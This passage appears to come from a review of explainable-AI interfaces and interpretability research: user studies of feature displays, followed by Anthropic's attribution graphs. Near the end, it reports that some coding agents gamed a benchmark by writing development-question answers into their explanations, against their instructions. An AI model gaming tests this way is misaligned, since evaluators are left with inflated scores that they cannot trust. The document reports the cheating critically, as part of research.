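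Zytek and colleagues tested an earlier version, which listed every feature, with 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists. After each case, the participants said which screens had helped them.

| Screen | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to the others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contributions for this case | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Typical feature values at each risk score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Trying out changes to the case | 16.4% | 22.6% |
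| Importance of each feature across all cases | 0% | 0% |

Screeners clearly preferred the contributions. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners had no time for a second screen, and that trying out changes helps only people who already have a "what if" question in mind. But the results don't include how often anyone used the table's controls to sort, filter or search. The cases combined real descriptions with synthetic feature values, so the researchers could not check whether the tool led to better decisions.

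The full list was too long for at least one participant, who wrote, "I only want to see the material risk and protective factors." In response, Zytek and colleagues added the ten-row default after the study. They also merged features that repeated each other. The model had a number for the child's age and a yes-or-no feature for each age group, so the table could show a large contribution for "less than 1 year old" and almost none for age. Adding these contributions gives one row for age and leaves the total unchanged.

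Hiding rows is fairly safe in this model because many of its features have a weight of zero or close to it. But when people were asked what made them trust the score, five answers mentioned the number of factors, such as "very few risk factors". A ten-row limit partly determines that number. The screen could avoid misleading people by showing how many risk and protective factors it has hidden and what they add up to.

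### Hiding, ordering and teaching

Designers can easily confuse the remedies for a long list, because all of them spare people from facing everything at once. If an interface hides some entries, the visible bars may no longer add up to the score. Ordering keeps every entry, so the total stays correct, but it changes which entries people read first. Zytek and colleagues warn that people may reach different decisions depending on whether the risk factors or the protective factors come first.

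Teaching in sequence helps people learn something from one case that they can use in the next. Sibyl hides and orders features but doesn't present cases in a teaching sequence, and screeners have as many rows to read on their hundredth case as on their first.

The remedies also need different tests. Researchers can test hiding and ordering features while the explanation is on the screen, but to test teaching, they have to remove the explanation and see what people still know.

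### A few weights first, then the exceptions

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) designed explanations that people could learn in stages. They compare this to physics lessons, where students learn Newton's laws before relativity. Their method first gives a rule for how the model treats typical cases, then explains unusual cases as changes to that rule.

Their example is a model that predicts house prices. In most houses, which are smaller, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the price. In larger houses, each bathroom adds $51,000 more than that, perhaps because the fittings are more luxurious. To make a complete example, suppose that every square foot adds $200 and every house starts at $50,000:

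Smaller houses: price = $50,000 + $200 × square feet + $17,000 × bathrooms

Larger houses: the same, + $51,000 × bathrooms

A small house with 1,000 square feet and two bathrooms comes to $284,000. For a large house with 3,000 square feet and three bathrooms, the basic rule gives $701,000 and the adjustment adds $153,000, for a total of $854,000. People who know the three numbers in the basic rule need to learn only one more for larger houses. Two separate formulas would have six numbers, and people would have to learn each weight twice because even similar weights would probably differ slightly.

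The software finds the groups by trying every split of the cases on one feature, such as floor area. It fits a weighted sum to the model's predictions on each side and keeps the split with the smallest combined error. It then sets as many of the adjustments as possible to zero. This makes the explanation easier to learn, but it can remove small, real differences.

Bo and colleagues compare this incremental method with three others. Using one formula for all houses is the easiest to remember but the least faithful to the model. Using a new formula for every house is the most faithful, but with four weights per formula, a hundred houses would need 400 numbers, too many to remember. Using a separate formula for each group of houses falls between these two. Bo and colleagues rate the incremental method as about as faithful as the group formulas and easier to remember.

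That rating is based on the number of weights, so it is a prediction about memory rather than a measurement. User studies also tested how well people understood and remembered the explanations. The most relevant comparison is between the incremental version and the separate formulas, because both divide the houses into groups and differ mainly in whether the second formula builds on the first.

The method makes short explanations more accurate, but it does not solve the problem of showing hundreds of features. It starts from a short formula, which already leaves out most of what a large model uses. The formula in Bo and colleagues' example screen has four features and a fixed adjustment. The screen also shows the formula's remaining error by placing its estimate next to the model's own prediction and indicating how far apart they are.

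This kind of teaching would be harder with an agent like the one in Tug of War. The weights in an integrated-gradient explanation change with every pair of actions, as if every house had its own formula. A designer would have to find a rule that held for most of the agent's choices before adding exceptions.

### Adding one feature at a time to a chart

Bars also can't show how features combine. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that shows these combinations by adding features to a chart one at a time.

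Suppose a model predicts hourly bicycle rentals, and the user wants to understand its prediction for an hour on a winter weekend. The user starts with the hour of the day, and FINCH draws a grey curve with peaks around the rush hours. When the user adds the weekend, a purple curve appears with a single peak in the afternoon. When the user adds winter, the weekend curve fades and a new purple curve appears, which is lower overall and especially low in the morning. If the user adds a fourth feature, the weekend curve disappears. The chart has at most three main curves: the original, the previous one and the current one.

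FINCH calculates each new curve by averaging the model's predictions for real records that resemble the case in the chosen features. It uses at least 50 records and at least the most similar 5% of the data. As the user adds features, close matches become rarer, so later curves may include records that are not very similar. The tool shows how closely the records match, which helps users decide how much to trust each curve.

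The change at each step also depends on the order in which users add features, so adding winter before the weekend produces different changes than adding it after. This is why SHAP averages over feature orders. The final curve is the same in either order as long as the hour stays on the horizontal axis, so users should rely on it more than on the size of any single step.

Features that the user has not added can still affect the curves. In another example, a model predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and FINCH's curve for ticket class differs from the one in a standard chart. Kleinau and colleagues suggest that first-class passengers had other advantages. A curve based on real passengers includes the effects of those advantages even when class is the only feature on the chart, so a user could easily attribute all their effects to class.

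Users also face a long list when they choose the next feature in FINCH. It draws a small chart for every candidate and ranks the candidates by how strongly they would interact with the features already chosen. The ranking is sensible, but a model with 461 features would still produce hundreds of charts.

Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine-learning experts. All five quickly understood how it selected records for one feature, but some needed help with several. They all struggled with an optional view that separates a feature's own effect from its interaction with the others, and only three felt they eventually understood it. One found the overview of features overwhelming. The experts rated the tool's usability highly, at 82 out of 100. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether adding features gradually is better than showing them together.

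### In sequence or all together

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Explaining AI Without Code*. They added three explanations to DashAI, a no-code program for training models. One ranks features by how much the model's performance falls when their values are shuffled, another shows how predictions change with a single feature, and the third lists SHAP contributions for one case. Ten people studied the explanations one after another, and ten studied them together. Each group had five novices and five experts.

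The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanations (U = 38, p = .38). A U of 38 means that the same group had the higher rating in 62 of the 100 possible pairs of one person from each group, counting ties as half. We would expect 50 if the arrangement made no difference.

We can conclude almost nothing from this because the study was so small. With ten people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which would be very large for a change in presentation. About half the time, a study of this size would miss an effect as large as the advantage of seeing two weights in the apartment experiments.

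Satisfaction is also an opinion, and although between 80% and 100% of people completed each task with the explanations, Abarca and colleagues do not split these figures by group. The tasks included comparing all three explanations at the end, which would have made the two groups' experiences more alike. The sequence consisted of three kinds of chart, so designers could not have used even a clear result to decide how to divide up a long list of features.

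### Checking a solution step by step

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, ran a larger experiment on written reasoning. Language models often answer a maths problem by writing out several steps, and a reader who wants to check the answer has to find any mistake among them. Zhou and colleagues took school-level problems with solutions of four to seven steps and presented them in four ways:

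- Plain text, with the whole solution visible.
- Text that appeared one step at a time, with buttons to go forwards and back.
- A diagram that connected the quantities, also one step at a time.
- Lines of simplified code, with controls for stepping through them.

The last three also had a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour. The analysis covered 125 undergraduates, who each judged ten solutions in one format. If they thought a solution was wrong, they had to identify the faulty step.

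| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The second column of results is better evidence than the first. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would score 90% in the first column, better than any of the four groups. In the second column, someone who guessed among four to seven steps would rarely find the right one. All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on the second measure (p = .045 for text in steps, .021 for code and below .001 for the diagram).

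People were a few seconds faster with the interactive formats, but no two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference in time, but they give the same test result (H = 13.12, p = .004) for time and both accuracy measures. This is almost certainly a mistake, so the overall tests are best ignored.

The experiment also can't show that people did better because they saw one step at a time. The code format did not hide the other steps, yet people did about as well with it as with text in steps. The summary and the colours may explain most of the improvement, because they made it easier to trace a number back to the problem. An experiment could separate their effect from that of showing one step at a time by adding the colours and summary to plain text.

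Readers can often check a step for faults using only the steps before it, so showing steps one at a time leaves out little that matters. But readers have to weigh feature attributions together, so an interface that showed them one by one would need to keep their total visible.

### What interaction costs

Interactive displays often take longer to use than static ones. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to use different displays to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Interactive displays improved understanding more but took longer. Applicants who want to understand a rejection may be happy to spend the extra time, but a screener who has to decide within ten minutes may not have it.

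Some kinds of interaction are also much harder to use than others. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds from photographs. The explanations marked important areas of the picture, listed important parts of the bird, or matched areas to training images. Everyone tried each type in one fixed and three interactive forms.

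In the filtered versions, a slider controlled how much of the explanation was visible, showing the most important parts first. Twelve people said this made the explanations less overwhelming. Eight used the slider to remove information and seven to add it gradually, so people don't agree on whether to start with a full list or a short one. People also rated the filtered versions as having more information than the fixed ones (p = .015), though four of them added that it was not too much.

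Another version showed details, such as the name of a bird part, when people moved the pointer over that part of the explanation. Eighteen people liked this, and as a group they preferred it to the fixed version (p < .01). One person said it gave more information but was easier to take in.

The third version let people edit the bird, such as by changing its wings from red to blue, and see how the explanation changed. Six parts with two options each made 64 possible birds, which twelve of the 24 people found overwhelming. In 61 of the 72 trials, people changed one part at a time and put it back before trying the next, because they could not separate the effects of several edits. Yet 20 people found the editable version useful for understanding how the model worked in general, and six used it to correct a misunderstanding of the fixed explanation.

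An agent's explanation has both kinds of control. Opening the forecasts behind a bar adds detail and leaves the other bars unchanged, like pointing at a bird part. Choosing a different action to compare is more like editing the bird, since every bar can change at once. A designer could make that change easier to follow by keeping the old bars visible in a faint colour, as FINCH does with its previous curve.

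Panigrahi and colleagues found no significant differences in how well people thought they understood the model. They did not measure whether this understanding was correct, and each person had only about two minutes with each explanation. They recommend a default view that is useful without interaction, which is good advice for a tool like Sibyl, whose users may never use its controls. They also warn that people might keep editing the explanation until it matches what they already believed.

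### Conclusions that the bars don't support

People can read every bar correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The model used only six features, so the length of the list did not cause their mistakes.

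The interviewees saw three explanations of one applicant's score. The first was a list of SHAP contributions. The second, an ICE plot, showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. The third was a counterfactual, the smallest set of changes that would give the applicant a better score.

All nine people could say which features had contributed most, but four also thought that the contributions showed how to improve the score. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". But the bars don't show whether a value is too low or too high. An applicant's number of loans, for example, might count against them because it is too high. All nine people also misread the ICE plots, taking the shape or steepness of the curves as a measure of how important each feature had been to the score.

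Xuan and colleagues then showed people all three explanations, which together contained the answer to every question, but this did not reliably correct the mistakes. People tended to stick with the explanation they liked best and use the others as confirmation. A chatbot that responded to each question with the right explanation did not solve the problem either, because it never told people why the original explanation could not answer the question.

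Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that checks each question against the explanation on the screen. If that explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, while ordinary software calculates the numbers.

In an online experiment, 316 people saw either SHAP contributions or ICE plots. Within each group, some people had only the explanation and a short description of it, some had a version of the chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and some had the full version. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

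| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SHAP, questions it can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, questions it can't answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, questions it can't answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised. It was not available during the test, so they had learned something they could apply to new cases. Their scores also rose on the questions the explanation could answer. Those scores would have fallen if the chatbot had simply made people doubt everything and choose "cannot tell" more often.

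People with only the explanation finished the whole study in an average of 10.1 minutes, compared with 15.7 for those who learned only its limits and 16.2 for those with the full chatbot. Extra time and practice may explain part of the improvement over having no chatbot, but they are unlikely to explain the full version's advantage over the limited one, because those two groups took about the same time.

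No group in the experiment had a chatbot that showed the right explanation without mentioning the limits of the original. Only the nine interviewees tried that version, so the evidence that people need both parts is weaker than the evidence that the combination works. Even with the full chatbot, people were wrong about more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

Users could make similar mistakes with the agents' explanations. A user who sees a fuel bar of zero in a comparison may conclude that the agent doesn't care about fuel, when both actions use the same amount. An on-demand display would let the user open the fuel forecasts and see that they are equal, but someone who already believes the agent doesn't care about fuel has no reason to open them. The interviewees kept their mistaken beliefs even with the right information in front of them. A short note beside the bar, saying that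 both actions use the same amount of fuel, would be more likely to prevent the mistake.

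## Graphs of thousands of features inside a language model

A language model has millions of learned features which, unlike the 131 forecasts of the larger Tug of War agent, don't come with names. Researchers have to name these features and work out how they affect one another.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to draw these effects as an attribution graph. Its nodes are mostly features, and its lines, or edges, are the effects of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time.

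A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. An attribution graph traces the highest scores back through the network to the words of the prompt.

### Replacing neurons with features

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position with large numbers of artificial neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons hard to interpret as nodes in a graph. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

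Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs using features instead of neurons. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises errors in the reproduced output. It also penalises feature activity, so most features are off most of the time. A feature that is active on only a few kinds of text is easier to name. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

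Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that only roughly approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on text where the next token was not too easy to predict. Its most likely token matched the original's half of the time.

To explain a particular prompt, they correct the copy by adding the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes" and keeping the original model's attention patterns. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. Error nodes have no known meaning. Like an "everything else" bar, they make the total right and show how much is still unexplained.

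### What an edge records

With the attention patterns and a few other quantities fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weight combines all the direct routes from one feature to the other, including those that pass through attention. The effects on a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total passes a threshold. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives +5 from a "Texas" feature, +4 from a "say a capital" feature and −1 from a third. Its total input is 8, so it becomes active if its threshold is 6.

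This is an additive attribution like the bars for an agent's choice, except that most of the contributors have contributors of their own. Explaining why "Texas" was active requires another list, so the graph grows quickly. A ten-token prompt activates about 2,350 features at Haiku's average. Each one can affect features in later layers at the same position or a later one, so there can be more than a million edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges.

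### Cutting the graph down

Most of those edges hardly affect the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues remove them in a step called pruning. They first take the absolute value of each edge's effect and rescale these values so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled values along it, and a node's influence on the answer is the sum of the strengths of all paths from that node to the answer.

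Suppose feature A supplies 60% of the input to "Austin" and feature B supplies 40%. Feature C supplies half of A's input and all of B's. C's influence on "Austin" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, although it has no direct edge to that word. If the matrix M holds all the rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where M² covers paths of two edges, M³ covers paths of three, and I is the identity matrix. The software can therefore calculate the total without following each path separately.

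It then keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence, and enough of the edges between them to account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the graph explains. Error nodes and removed nodes count as unexplained. They could generally cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing completeness by only 20%.

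They also pruned the graph for one prompt to four different sizes. The prompt asked the model to complete an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 reduces its completeness by a third. No cutoff is obviously right, and Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand to keep the graphs manageable.

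Unlike a minimal sufficient explanation, a pruned graph might not contain enough features to make the model choose the same word. But it keeps strong effects that nearly cancel each other out, which a single combined bar would hide.

### Opening features and grouping them

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues consider this too much to take in at once, so they built a display that shows a node's details when the user clicks it. These include examples of text where the feature is active, the words it promotes, and its connections to other features. The user can follow a path through the graph, return to earlier nodes, and collect the important ones in a smaller graph.

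Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs "not particularly useful" without such an interface, and they call the interface one of their most important contributions. They work with long lists of features every day, so their view strongly supports Lin and colleagues' recommendation, although they report their experience rather than a comparison with another display.

The user also has to name the features. Those in early and late layers are easiest to name, because early features often respond to particular words and late features often make particular words more likely in the output. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, so they are harder to name.

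Addition is a rare case in which researchers can check their guesses about what a feature does. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they had made numerous mistakes when they named features from ordinary text. For example, they had thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. Names for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of harmful request, are probably even less reliable.

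Several features often do nearly the same job, so the researchers combine them into groups called supernodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated all three as one. No single feature represented "say 'during'" either. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with that word, and no feature was active for all twelve.

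Grouping makes the graph much smaller, but it depends on the researcher's judgement. Researchers put one feature in a "Michael Jordan" group even though it responded more strongly to the word "synergy". Lin and colleagues' charts also cluster 131 forecasts, but the forecasts' names made it clear which belonged together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically and found that no method could produce all the groups they needed. They add that grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

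### From Dallas to Austin

In one of the clearest examples, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two steps.

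The graph describes the corrected copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this reading by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

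Other tests matched the predictions less closely. To add 36 and 59, Haiku appears to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had taken the last digit from 9 + 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, with the last digit from 6 + 6, but it gave 91.

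These tests are also easier to pass than they may appear. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when a graph has a direct edge from one feature to another, their test method almost guarantees the expected effect. The informative results are the effects further along the path and the change in the model's answer. Turning features off was often not enough to change an answer, so the researchers had to push them to negative values.

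Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The copy and the original responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but their responses diverged quickly over later layers. Long chains of reasoning in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones.

### How often the graphs help

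Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method worked, a trained user could spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours, though tests took further time. These are informal estimates from people who helped build the tools. Lindsey and colleagues also say that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

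Each graph explains the choice of one token. Reading a separate graph for every token in a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours, at one to two hours per graph. As with the game agents, someone has to decide which choices are worth examining.

The method fails most clearly when the answer depends mainly on where the model attends. In one example, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options and correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to features for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph could not show why the model attended to that option.

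Inactive features can also matter, but a graph contains only active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and turn off when it recognises a famous name, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan would leave them out. The researchers found these features by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This is a kind of contrastive explanation, but the user has to think of the right comparison.

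### The public version on Neuronpedia

Anthropic later released open-source tools for making the graphs and used them on two small public models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. It put examples on Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the features of language models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software library, which non-programmers can use through the same site.

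According to the library's PyPI download page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, users can compute a graph, explore and annotate it in a browser, and set features to any value to see how the model's output changes. Setting features is especially useful because it lets users test a plausible interpretation of the graph.

The library needs a transcoder already trained for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Once the transcoder exists, anyone can use it on any number of prompts.

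The public interface is the one that accompanied the original papers, a simplified version of what Anthropic uses internally. Lindsey and colleagues warn that it is fairly complex and takes time to learn, so newcomers will probably need longer than the one to two hours the researchers report.

### Next words compared with actions

Candidate words compete much as an agent's actions do. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a 65% probability. One path in the graph starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of several sports. Another starts from "Michael Jordan", raises the score of "basketball" and lowers that of "football".

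The effects on each word's score add up, so a user could subtract one word's effects from the other's, feature by feature, as a reward difference explanation does for two actions. Suppose the sport features add 3 to both words' scores, while the Jordan features add 2 to the score for "basketball" and take 1 from the score for "football". The sport features cancel out, and the Jordan features account for the whole difference of 3. That difference would make "basketball" about 20 times as likely as "football", because each point multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

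A word's score sets how likely the model is to write that word. Unlike an action value, it does not forecast future reward. A graph can therefore help to explain why the model wrote "basketball", but it has no bars showing expected reward.

Some learned features represent words the model plans to write later. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it wrote a line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

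These features resemble the Tug of War agent's forecasts, except that the features' names are guesses. A forecast of base damage has a fixed meaning even when its value is wrong, but a user of an attribution graph has to check the labels as well as the numbers.

### AI systems as readers

AI systems could do some of this reading. As of March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels for features but generally found human labels more reliable. Newer systems may do better, such as SAGE (2026), which uses an AI agent to explain learned features.

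In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) design models for AI systems to read. (Chandan Singh led this work, which is separate from the kitchen study by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues.) They asked coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to invent methods for predicting numbers from tables of data. Each method had to predict accurately and produce a text description of its fitted model that another language model could use.

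The test is a form of forward simulation. A language model is given only the description, such as "y = 2.98 × x0 + 1.97 × x1 + 0.03 × x2 + 0.01", and answers a question about it. It might have to predict y for new inputs, name the most important feature, or find the input that produces a given output. Of the 200 questions, the coding agents worked with 43, and the researchers kept the other 157 for a final test.

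The best designs combined accuracy with readable descriptions. One predicted almost as well as TabPFN, the most accurate existing method in the comparison, and its descriptions led to correct answers on 71% of the final questions, compared with 17% for TabPFN. In a realistic test, four AI agents analysed 13 datasets and scored 8% to 73% higher with the new designs. Telling them to use other packages of readable models made little difference. However, another language model assigned the scores by comparing each analysis with one by human experts.

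Some questions involved making predictions from different numbers of features, so they give a first idea of whether long lists are hard for AI readers too. The pass rates cover all the models in the experiments, old and new.

| Question set | Features in the data | Correct answers |
|---|---|---:|
| Development | 5, all active | 27% |
| Development | 8 | 46% |
| Development | 12, all active | 24% |
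| Development | 20, of which 4 active | 35% |
| Final | 2–4 | 29% |
| Final | 7–9, all active | 90% |
| Final | 10–18, of which 3–4 active | 58% |

Accuracy does not fall steadily as the number of features grows. This doesn't rule out an effect of description length, because the questions also differed in other ways and each row covers only one to three questions. To measure that effect, researchers would have to ask the same question about the same description before and after adding features.

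Several of the successful designs kept their descriptions short with fixed limits, such as a maximum number of features. Some also printed a simpler formula than the one they used to make predictions. This made the description easier to use but less faithful to the model, which is the same compromise designers make for human readers.

Some coding agents cheated by writing answers to the development questions into the descriptions, against their instructions. Those designs did much worse on the final questions. An AI system that writes explanations for another AI system can therefore get a high score without explaining anything. Singh and colleagues also say it is unclear how well their test measures whether people would understand the descriptions.

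An attribution graph would be a much harder test than these short formulas, but researchers could score it in a similar way. They could give an AI reader the graph for the Dallas prompt, ask it to predict what the model would answer without its "Texas" features, and then suppress those features to check the prediction. People could take the same test, which would show whether the same groupings of features help both people and AI readers.
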